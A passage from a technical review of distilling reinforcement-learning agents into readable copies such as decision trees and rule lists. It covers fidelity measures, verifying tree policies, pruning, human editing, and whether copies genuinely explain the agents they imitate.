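*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) multiplies each term by a weight that depends on the return the agent later collected. This gives the agent's more successful decisions more influence on the copy, but a high return can follow a decision that mattered little. In the delivery example, the agent's expected return is 10 in all three states, so weights based on it would be equal, even though a mistake at the crossing lowers the return 20 times as much.

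A small squared error can limit the loss of return if small changes in state or action have only small effects. Under this condition, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the student's return using the distance between its actions and the optimal policy's in the states that the optimal policy visits. The policies must also be smooth, which a decision tree is not, because its action jumps at every threshold.

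#### Counting what a disagreement costs

*Value-weighted disagreement* adds up what the copy's different choices cost. For a copy that always takes the same action in a given state, Garrido-Merchán uses the identity

return(agent) − return(copy) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) · A(s, agent's action)

The sum covers the states in which the agent and the copy disagree. A is the advantage of taking the agent's action once and then following the copy, and it is negative wherever the copy's choice was better. VIPER reverses this, using the agent's values in the states the copy visits.

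These costs are much more informative than a count of disagreements. Garrido-Merchán tested both measures on a small game in which the player fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The copies disagreed with the agent in about 5% of states, weighted as above. If every disagreement had the highest possible cost, the difference in return could be as large as 990, but no policy can get a return above 1 in this game. Adding up the actual costs gave the true difference, 0.073 in the copy's favour. The exact calculation required a list of all 16,944 states that the player could reach, so larger tasks would need estimates.

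#### Matching a whole episode

*Trajectory match* measures whether the copy would choose the same action as the agent at every step of an episode. If the copy agrees with the agent on 99% of steps and its mistakes are independent, the probability of a perfect match over 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A 50% chance of a perfect match would require 99.65% agreement per step.

Mistakes are rarely independent, though, so the true share of episodes in which the copy matches the agent throughout could be very different. At 99% agreement, the copy makes an average of two mistakes per 200-step episode. If every episode contained exactly two, none would match throughout, but if the copy were wrong at every step of one episode in a hundred and right everywhere else, 99% of episodes would match. A study of whole-episode agreement should therefore count the matching episodes directly.

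A perfect match is also a strict standard, since one harmless difference fails it. A less strict measure is the distance between the states the two policies reach after a fixed number of steps, which also reveals errors that build up over time. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict an agent's actions and the environment's response, so that they can look for likely failures without running a simulator. The model works from its own earlier predictions, so its errors can build up in the same way.

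### An early set of measures

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) scores copies by action agreement, return, number of parameters and *value error*. Value error is the typical difference between the agent's return and the copy's when both start from the same states. It compares performance more than behaviour, because two policies that earn the same return in different ways have no value error.

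Dahlin and colleagues trained trees with two to nine levels of tests to drive a car out of a valley, and checked their agreement with the agent on a grid of 10,000 states. For ordinary trees, agreement rose steadily with depth, and those with at least seven levels matched or slightly beat the agent's return. Value error hardly changed with depth. The researchers concluded that agreement predicted return better than value error did, which is surprising because value error is itself calculated from returns. The choice of starting states may explain this result. They measured value error from 400 points spread over the whole range of positions and speeds, but real episodes always begin with the car at rest near the bottom of the valley.

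They suspected a similar problem in CartPole, where agreement and value error had no clear relationship with return for some models. The grid probably included many states that a good controller rarely reaches.

In a car-racing game, the state is an image, so a grid of states isn't practical and agreement was measured on held-out frames instead. The models tested also included kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the new image with stored examples. Kernel machines with up to about 60% agreement could not drive usefully, while those with perfect agreement matched the agent's return.

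The perfect scores may overstate how well the copy agrees with the agent on new frames. The ten training episodes on each track contained 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 frames in total, all multiples of ten, and the car always started from the same point. This suggests that the agent drove the same lap ten times. If so, a randomly chosen tenth of the frames would consist almost entirely of images that were also in the copy's training data. Holding out whole episodes with different starting points would be a better test.

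### High fidelity with low return, and the reverse

In CartPole, one of Garrido-Merchán's rule lists had nine rules and agreed with the agent in about 90% of held-out states, but it scored about 210 while the agent scored 490. The rules pushed the cart towards the side where the pole was tipping, which is generally right, but their thresholds were too coarse and the errors accumulated.

Fidelity can even rise while the copy remains useless. In a task of landing a spacecraft, Garrido-Merchán trained rule lists only on states from the agent's runs. Finer thresholds improved their agreement with the agent, but the rule lists still crashed the spacecraft, with returns between −467 and −240. Training with DAgger raised the return to 155, compared with the agent's 221, with a fidelity of about 78%. A fidelity score means little without knowing how much mistakes hurt performance in the task, since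 78% was enough for a fairly good lander but 90% was too low for a pole balancer.

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) describes a more extreme failure, though the copy was a neural network and not a readable model. Jia compressed a robot-arm policy from 12 layers to eight and tested both versions on 600 recorded trajectories. The copy predicted the gripper's movements 99.6% as accurately as the original and was equally good at predicting the arm's direction. On a simulated task of putting an aubergine in a basket, the original succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the copy in none. The copy often moved or grasped the aubergine but never got it to the basket.

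Jia computed the offline scores by comparing each policy with the recorded actions, not with the other policy, so the scores don't measure fidelity. Two policies that are each 90% accurate can disagree in up to 20% of cases if their mistakes don't overlap. Further training on the original data didn't help. Jia then replaced half of the training data with the original policy's runs in the simulator, and the copy succeeded in 18 of 36 new attempts, compared with 17 for the original.

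A copy can also do well by disagreeing with the agent. In the key-and-door game, Garrido-Merchán stopped training some agents early, copied them into rules, and edited the rules, keeping only changes that raised the return. The edited programs reached the best possible return in 14 of 15 runs and came very close in the other. They matched the agent only about 71% of the time, and editing increased their disagreement with the agent's preferred actions from 29% to 32%. Garrido-Merchán rightly calls the result a repaired program rather than a faithful clone.

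Ringer and Tokic also found that their spacecraft-landing tree did much better than its teacher, and they suggest that the teacher had overfitted. For two simulated running robots, the trees scored far below their teachers.

Combining fidelity and task performance into one score can hide how a program does on each. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) selects programs by adding fidelity on the teacher's recorded states to a score for travel time, with equal weights. A program scoring 0.95 for fidelity and 0.60 for travel time would tie with one scoring 0.60 for fidelity and 0.95 for travel time. The sum may be a reasonable guide for a search, but readers need both scores to tell such programs apart.

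### What always choosing one action would score

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied an agent that manages a simulated grid with 14 substations. The agent relieves overloaded lines by changing the connections inside a substation, choosing from 219 possible actions. They recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the agent's probabilities and used all three as labels. They fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and a forest of 100 trees, then ran each policy for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks of simulated time.

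| | Agent | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the agent's top action | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Top-3 agreement | – | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Mean reward | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Episodes lasting the full three weeks | 37 | 59 | 59 |

The forest's lower agreement is surprising because it can represent much more complicated policies than the small tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest smoothed over contradictory labels, while the small tree learned the dominant ones. The random labels may well have lowered the forest's agreement, but probably not through smoothing. Averaging over many labels helps a model identify the agent's preferred action, and the small tree averages over more labels than the forest does. One of its leaves covers 89.6% of the samples, while the trees in the forest have an average of 954 leaves each.

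More likely, the forest smoothed too little. Suppose the agent chooses action A 60% of the time and B 40%. Among three random labels, A is in the majority only 65% of the time, but among 101 labels it is in the majority about 98% of the time. A forest that follows small groups of labels will therefore often get the agent's top action wrong. Voting among its 100 trees doesn't fully solve the problem, because all the trees learn from the same noisy labels. Training both models on the agent's top action, or limiting each of the forest's trees to 100 leaves, would test this explanation.

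The study also lacks a simple baseline, such as always choosing action 147, which changes the connections at one substation. The tree's large leaf always chooses this action. If the leaf covers the same share of the test states, the tree chooses action 147 in at least 89.6% of them. The tree disagrees with the agent in only 21.7% of test states, so action 147 must be the agent's top choice in at least 67.9%. This baseline would therefore score at least 67.9%, which is higher than the forest's score.

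By the same reasoning, this program could score up to 88.7%, which would also beat the tree. Even at best, the 100-leaf tree makes only about a third fewer errors than always choosing one fixed action. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* distinguishes a measure of disagreement from a *skill score*, which compares a model with a reference predictor. The tree's 78.3% agreement shows at most modest skill, even though it looks good on its own.

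Dmitruka and Freivalds note that the agent chooses partly at random and can pick a poor action, while its copies always make the same choice in the same state. To test whether this explains the gain in reward, they could have run the agent with its top action every time. They could also have run the program that always chooses action 147. The tree and the forest lasted almost the same total number of steps, 472,802 and 472,804, despite a 15-point difference in fidelity. Perhaps a few changes of connections account for most of the survival time, and the disagreements hardly affect it.

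### Balancing the pole with the wrong forces

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy an agent that balances a pole by applying any force between −3 and 3. They gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its turning speed, so that a single test could account for both. While recording the agent, they added random noise to its actions so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls.

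The finished tree had at most seven levels and balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the agent did. It can only choose from a limited set of forces, so it can't reproduce the agent's actions exactly. Al-Tamari and Kadour list two measures of fidelity, mean squared error and R², which compares the squared error with the variation in the agent's actions, but they report no value for either. Their plot shows that the tree's forces broadly follow the agent's, but readers can't tell how much error the tree made while still balancing the pole in every test episode.

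The tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, while the agent's force changed smoothly. The return didn't capture this difference because the reward is 1 for every step with the pole upright, however rough the control. On a real machine, rough control could cause wear. The paper is also inconsistent about how far the pole swung. It gives a range of about ±0.5 radians, but an episode should end at ±0.2095, so the figures can't support its claim of a safe margin.

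A copy with a lower action error can still do worse at the task, because the direction of errors matters as well as their size. Suppose the agent applies almost no force when the pole is balanced. A copy that alternates between 1 and −1 has a mean squared error of 1, but its pushes largely cancel out. A copy that always pushes with a force of 0.3 has an error of only 0.09, but the cart will drift unless another rule corrects it. Adding a constant correction doesn't always fix a consistent error. In four difficult episodes, Jia's compressed robot policy lifted the arm too little, but adding a constant upward correction didn't help it reach the basket.

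### When the agent acts at random

Many agents assign a probability to each action and sample from those probabilities. A researcher must then decide whether the target is the agent's most probable action or its sampled behaviour, which can perform very differently. When Garrido-Merchán stopped training early in the key-and-door game, always taking the most probable action gave a return about 0.47 lower than sampling did. The best possible return was 0.81.

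Measuring how often the copy picks the agent's most probable action gives each state a fixed correct answer, but it exaggerates small preferences. If the agent goes left 51% of the time and right 49% in a given state, a copy that always goes right there scores zero, even though the agent goes right almost half the time.

If the test uses one recorded action per state instead, even a perfect copy will often appear wrong. Suppose the agent chooses left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Two independent draws from the agent match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This is the *resampling level*, the agent's rate of agreement with itself. A copy with exactly the right probabilities would also match a recorded action 58% of the time.

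The resampling level is a useful reference, but a copy can exceed it. A copy that always goes left, and never right, would match 70% of the recorded actions, more than the perfect copy would. For a random agent, comparing probabilities is therefore better where possible. A tree can provide them as the share of each action in a leaf. One standard measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for the perfect copy and 0.3 for the one that always goes left.

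Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, used the resampling level to score a copy of language-model agents trading in a simulated market. The measurement problem is the same as for a reinforcement-learning agent, although the target wasn't trained by reinforcement learning for this task and the copy was a neural network. They asked the language model to repeat each of 1,998 buy-or-sell decisions 20 times. In one version the model kept its recorded analysis of the market, and in the other it wrote a new analysis each time.

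| | Recorded analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Target's agreement with itself | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Copy's agreement with the target | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Copy's score divided by the target's | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Same ratio for a constant answer | 53.4% | 63.6% |

The scores average the share of correct answers on purchases and on sales, so a program that always buys or always sells gets 50%. The ratio makes a copy look better when the target is inconsistent, as the constant program's higher ratio in the right-hand column shows. Subtracting 50% from both scores before dividing gives 94% and 79%. The copy still does well with the recorded analysis, but the gap between it and the target is much clearer when it has to produce its own. Niu and colleagues present the ratio as a diagnostic, not as proof that the copy is equivalent to the target.

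### What a fidelity figure should come with

These measures correspond only partly to those from the coaching experiments:

| When copying an agent | In the coaching experiments |
|---|---|
| Fidelity, with missing decisions counted as failures | The correct share in target agreement |
| Fidelity, with wrong and missing decisions listed separately | All three shares in target agreement |
| Agreement with an intermediate model that supplied the labels or advice | Conformance |
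| Value-weighted disagreement, trajectory match and return | No equivalent, because there were no rewards or sequences |

When the agent labels every state with its own action, as in DAgger, target agreement and conformance are the same. They differ if the copy learns from an intermediate model. Suppose researchers distil a network into a large tree and then use the tree to coach a short list of rules. Agreement between the list and the tree is conformance, while agreement between the list and the network is fidelity. The error bound from the coaching experiments applies only if both error rates are measured on the same states, so researchers can't combine the list's error rate in its own runs with the tree's error rate in the network's runs.

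A useful account of fidelity should therefore state:

- whether the target is the agent's favourite action, its random choices or an intermediate model;
- which policy's runs the test states come from, how the study weights them, and whether it held out whole episodes;
- how often the copy abstains and what takes over when it does;
- what the commonest action would score and, if the agent acts at random, how often it agrees with itself;
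- the returns of the copy and the agent under the same conditions, with their variation between runs.

For an invented CartPole tree, the report could be as short as this: "We ran the agent and the tree for 100 new episodes each. The tree chose the agent's top-ranked action in 97% of the states the agent visited and 91% of the states the tree visited. Always pushing left would have matched that action in 52% and 55% of those states, respectively. The tree never abstained. Its average return was 455 (standard deviation 60), compared with 490 (standard deviation 20) for the agent when it always took its top-ranked action."

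## What a readable copy lets people check

A high-fidelity copy can still be too large to read, and even a small one can mislead people about the agent. A computer can check every path through a tree of any size, but a person can read and edit only a small one.

### Checking every path

Suppose a trolley moves one metre per step along a track. Its tree has a single test: move right if the position is below 0, otherwise move left. The trolley starts anywhere between −1 and 3 and must stay between −4 and 4. A simulation can try only some of the starting points, but a program can follow all of them at once:

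1. Split the starting positions at the tree's threshold. Those below 0 move right and end up between 0 and 1. The rest move left and end up between −1 and 2. After one step, the trolley is therefore somewhere between −1 and 2.
2. Do the same with this interval. After two steps, the trolley is between −1 and 1.
3. Repeat. The trolley is still between −1 and 1, so it can never leave this interval and is safe forever.

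*Reachability analysis* suits decision trees because each test splits the set of states in two, and all the states that reach a leaf get the same action. A neural network's boundaries between actions are much harder to follow.

When chance plays a part, a program can calculate the probability of an accident instead. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* does this for five simulated drones that exchange messages while they look for three targets on a grid. The method has four stages:

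1. **Choose features.** Trees that used only the drones' raw observations matched the neural policies in 78.2% of decisions. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received raised this to 97.9%.
2. **Fit the trees.** Each drone's tree learns from 100,000 state-action pairs, recorded over 1,000 episodes. With 15 levels of tests, a tree has about 1,800 inner nodes. With 20 levels it has about 4,200, but fidelity rises only to 98.3%.
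3. **Translate the trees.** PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic systems, needs a model with a finite number of states. The translation therefore uses whole numbers, so that "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The model usually takes the tree's action, but sometimes takes a random one to allow for leaves whose examples disagree.
4. **Check the requirements.** Five drones have too many joint states to check together. For collisions, PRISM checks each of the ten pairs, and the researchers add up the probabilities. The sum can't be lower than the probability that any two drones collide. In each check, the other drones follow statistical patterns estimated from separate runs.

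The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculated collision probability was 0.3% per episode, against a limit of 1%. One of the two unmet requirements was for the team to find all three targets in 50% of episodes, but it did so in 43.8%.

These results are weaker than a proof because the fourth stage relies on estimates. For seven drones, the researchers allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, and conclude that the collision probability would still be well below 1%. That can't be right, since the allowance alone exceeds 1%. They do say elsewhere that they don't claim provably cautious bounds.

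### What a proof about the tree says about the agent

Even a perfect proof about a tree covers the original agent only while the two choose the same actions. If both start in the same state, they stay together until their first disagreement, and after that the proof says nothing about the agent. Let ε be the share of decisions on which they disagree and H the number of steps in an episode. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most Hε, so

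P(agent has an accident) ≤ P(tree has an accident) + Hε

The drone study gives this bound and states that it is useless in practice. With 2.1% disagreement and 200 steps, the upper bound on the probability of a collision is 4.2, but no probability can exceed 1. Guaranteeing a probability below 1% would require the tree to disagree with the agent on no more than one decision in about 29,000, or one in about 143,000 if five drones each make a decision at every step.

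Average fidelity also doesn't show where the disagreements are. Suppose a tree and an agent differ in one state in 10,000. In that state, another drone is straight ahead, and the tree stops but the agent doesn't. Fidelity is 99.99% and the tree is provably safe, but the agent crashes whenever it reaches that state.

In the drone study, only 7% of disagreements happened within two cells of another drone, but that is still about 1.5 per full-length episode across the five drones. Most must have been harmless, because the neural policies collided in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes. Their other safety results were also within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. This is good evidence about the agents, but it comes from running them and would be just as good without the trees. Simulation also can't rule out rare accidents. Even 10,000 episodes without an accident would show, with 95% confidence,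 only that the accident rate was below about 0.03%.

A tree may also have faults that the agent it copies doesn't. Bastani and colleagues checked a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. The tree scored perfectly in testing, but a logic solver found a case in which the paddle swung back and forth and missed a ball that had started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't make this mistake, though the researchers had no way of knowing whether it made others.

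Anyone who needs a guarantee about the network therefore has to check the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes methods for doing so. The simplest methods take a set of similar inputs, such as all the sensor readings that could come from an obstacle straight ahead, and look for one that makes the network choose "forward". In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and the result covers only a single decision. Checking whole episodes also requires a model of the environment and takes even longer.

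Trees are much quicker to check than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a Pong state could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. For a neural network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds per state for four states, and the program had not finished the fifth after an hour. Newer tools are better, but Marzari and colleagues still describe a difficult trade-off between speed and precision for policies with many inputs.

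### Putting the tree in charge

If the tree replaces the agent, a proof about the tree doesn't need to be transferred to the agent. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by adding one test at the top, which chose a safer action in the case that had gone wrong. They then used the solver to prove that the tree never loses. They only had to show that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen is always on its way back up within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to the next fall. The proof took less than five seconds.

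The VIPER proof for CartPole covered only the first ten steps, which was far too few. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) selected three VIPER trees and three policies trained directly on reward, all with average scores of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed a ten-step check, but the verification program couldn't prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For two of the VIPER trees, the researchers found real episodes that failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

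A tree can fail the check and still be safe. The program tracks sets of states as boxes, which can be slightly larger than the sets themselves, so it may report an accident that could never happen. But when it reports that a tree is safe, it has proved this, provided that its model of the environment is right.

König and colleagues also used failed checks to improve trees that had been trained on reward. They traced each failure back to earlier states, started half the new training episodes there, and checked the tree again. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, compared with at least 85 when all episodes had ordinary starts. But the average score fell from 496 to 423. In a task where a car must drive out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. With ordinary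 starts, 46 runs did, so much of the improvement came from more training and checking.

Researchers could repair a distilled tree in the same way, though the extra training might lower its fidelity. If the network stays in control, repairing the tree doesn't make the network safer.

### Measuring readability without readers

A tree with 15 levels needs at most 15 tests to reach a decision, even if it has 1,800 tests in total. Following one decision is therefore much easier than understanding the whole policy. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* estimates the effort of each separately, without human subjects. It uses the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for reading the whole program.

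The researchers first rewrote each policy as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time, because optimised software can make large and small policies look equally simple. They distilled agents into about 40,000 policies, including ordinary trees, trees that test combinations of features, weighted sums and small neural networks. Trees were quicker to run than neural networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

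No type of policy offered the best trade-off between readability and reward in every task. A small neural network did best in a spacecraft-landing task, while a tree did best in Pong. In the spacecraft task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. In Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state, none of the distilled policies reached the score that counted as solving the game.

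The measures agree with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. They are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but the computation a policy requires is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a person to follow. For example, a processor can multiply by 22.592 almost instantly, which most people can't easily do in their heads. Neither measure accounts for whether a reader knows what the features mean.

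For very large trees, the drone study suggests extracting parts with 8 to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions. An auditor could read these, but would have to trust that the extraction hadn't left out anything important.

#### Cutting a tree down

Another option is to prune the whole tree. Ringer and Tokic compared three methods. One limits the number of levels, and another stops splitting where most of the examples already agree. The third removes the parts the policy visits least, runs the smaller tree, and undoes the cut if the reward falls too far. After each cut, all three merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

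The third method did best in most tasks. These are some of its results for a version of the spacecraft task with continuous controls, where the original network averaged 262 and a score of 200 counts as solving the task:

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

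The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the largest tree's reward at 3% of its size. It also did much better than the tree with 121 leaves, so a search that stopped at the first large drop in reward would have missed it. But the scores vary a lot, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. The 32-leaf tree needs to be tested on new episodes before anyone relies on it.

Removing rarely visited branches is also risky because some of them handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic check the reward for this reason, but this only detects emergencies that come up in the test episodes. A cut that made the tree fail from 12 in 100 million starting states would almost certainly pass the reward check. It is therefore safer to prune first, then run the formal check and measure fidelity again.

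### Editing trees and working with them

Small trees let people correct a policy without retraining it. Kohler and colleagues did this with Seaquest, a game whose manual tells players to rescue divers. The rewards came mainly from killing enemies, so the agent and its copy rarely brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of a 32-node program that moves the submarine up if the first diver's horizontal position is above zero. The share of games in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The new line takes priority over every other test in the program, so a careful editor would also check what happens when an enemy is overhead.

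In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated. One of the six tests in the Pong program used the paddle's position, so the program scored worse in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Using the ball's position instead prevented the drop and made no difference in the normal game. For Tennis, the researchers trained a separate 32-node tree for each side of the net and joined them with one test. The combined tree did better than a single tree with 32 or 64 nodes.

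The researchers made these edits themselves. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether other people could do the same. Fifty participants played a cooking game with a simulated partner, for four rounds in each of two kitchens. The partners' trees were trained directly on reward and had only two or three leaves after pruning. One group could edit the tree between rounds, one could only look at it, and one played with the same tree without seeing it. A fourth group's partner retrained itself between rounds, and a fifth group's partner was a neural network.

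In the larger kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it. Looking at it gave no measurable advantage over not seeing it. Editing gave no significant advantage in the smaller kitchen, where the neural partner beat all four tree groups. However, the neural partner was already stronger in simulations of the two kitchens, scoring 403 and 295 compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. The study had only ten people in each group, so it is modest evidence that readability helps most when people can act on what they read.

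#### Turning a path into an explanation

People who don't want to read a decision tree can have a language model explain it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, copy an agent into a tree with DAgger, find the path for the current state, and ask a language model to explain the action using that path. In a search-and-rescue game, an engineer moving east might be going to clear rubble or exploring first. In cases where the engineer was exploring but either strategy would fit the move, GPT-4 identified the right one 90% of the time when given the path. Without the path it never did, even when it saw examples of the agent's past actions instead.

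In a study with 29 participants, people predicted the agent's next action better with these path-based explanations than with no explanation. Their predictions did not differ significantly from those made with explanations written by an expert. Participants predicted much worse with explanations based on past actions, but they didn't significantly prefer the path-based ones. They also couldn't reliably spot false statements. People's opinions are therefore a poor test of whether an explanation works. This weakens another result from Kohler and colleagues, whose Pong program got the highest ratings for interpretability and trust from 19 machine-learning practitioners. Asking the practitioners to predict the program's next move would have been a better test.

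### Whose reasons are these?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining one model with a copy. If the copy always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees only 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which. Even a copy that makes the same predictions as the original may reach them differently. For example, a program might predict reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race, a rule based on race could match many of the program's predictions while misdescribing how the program works. Rudin recommends using readable models from the start when the stakes are high, and calling copies "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

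A tree can match a policy's actions without showing the reasons for them, as in one example that Kohler and colleagues present as a success. They copied a human expert's policy for fertilising maize, which they describe as giving set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree matched the expert's actions 100% of the time, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from a measure of nitrogen, and later tests use grain weight and biomass. A reader would wrongly conclude that the expert checked how the crop had grown.

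Rudin's advice is easy to follow for CartPole but harder for a simulated walking robot, where Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree scored 1,815 and the network scored 3,917. If only the network works well enough, researchers have to choose between an imperfect copy and some other way of studying the network.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that models designed to be interpretable can also mislead people. Its example is attention, a part of some neural networks that seems to show which inputs matter but has often proved unreliable. This warning is fair for complicated models, but it applies much less to a small decision tree that controls the agent itself, because the tree's tests are the whole computation.

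Zhang and colleagues have a better reply. They accept that a path through a copied tree may not reflect how the agent really decides, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People use rough ideas of how other people and pets think to predict what they will do, and the participants' improved predictions show that a rough account of an agent can help in the same way. How rough it can be depends on its purpose. An account that occasionally leads to a wrong guess may be good enough for a rescue worker who needs to know where a robot will go next, but not for a safety inspector deciding whether to approve the robot.

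A copy can also help people decide what to test on the agent. The Pong tree uses the opponent's height, but the network may not, because a network that relied only on the ball would have produced almost the same labels. Researchers can check this by making the opponent stand still. A network that relies on the opponent should then play worse, while one that follows only the ball should be largely unaffected. Kohler and colleagues report that earlier researchers ran this test and that many trained policies played worse.
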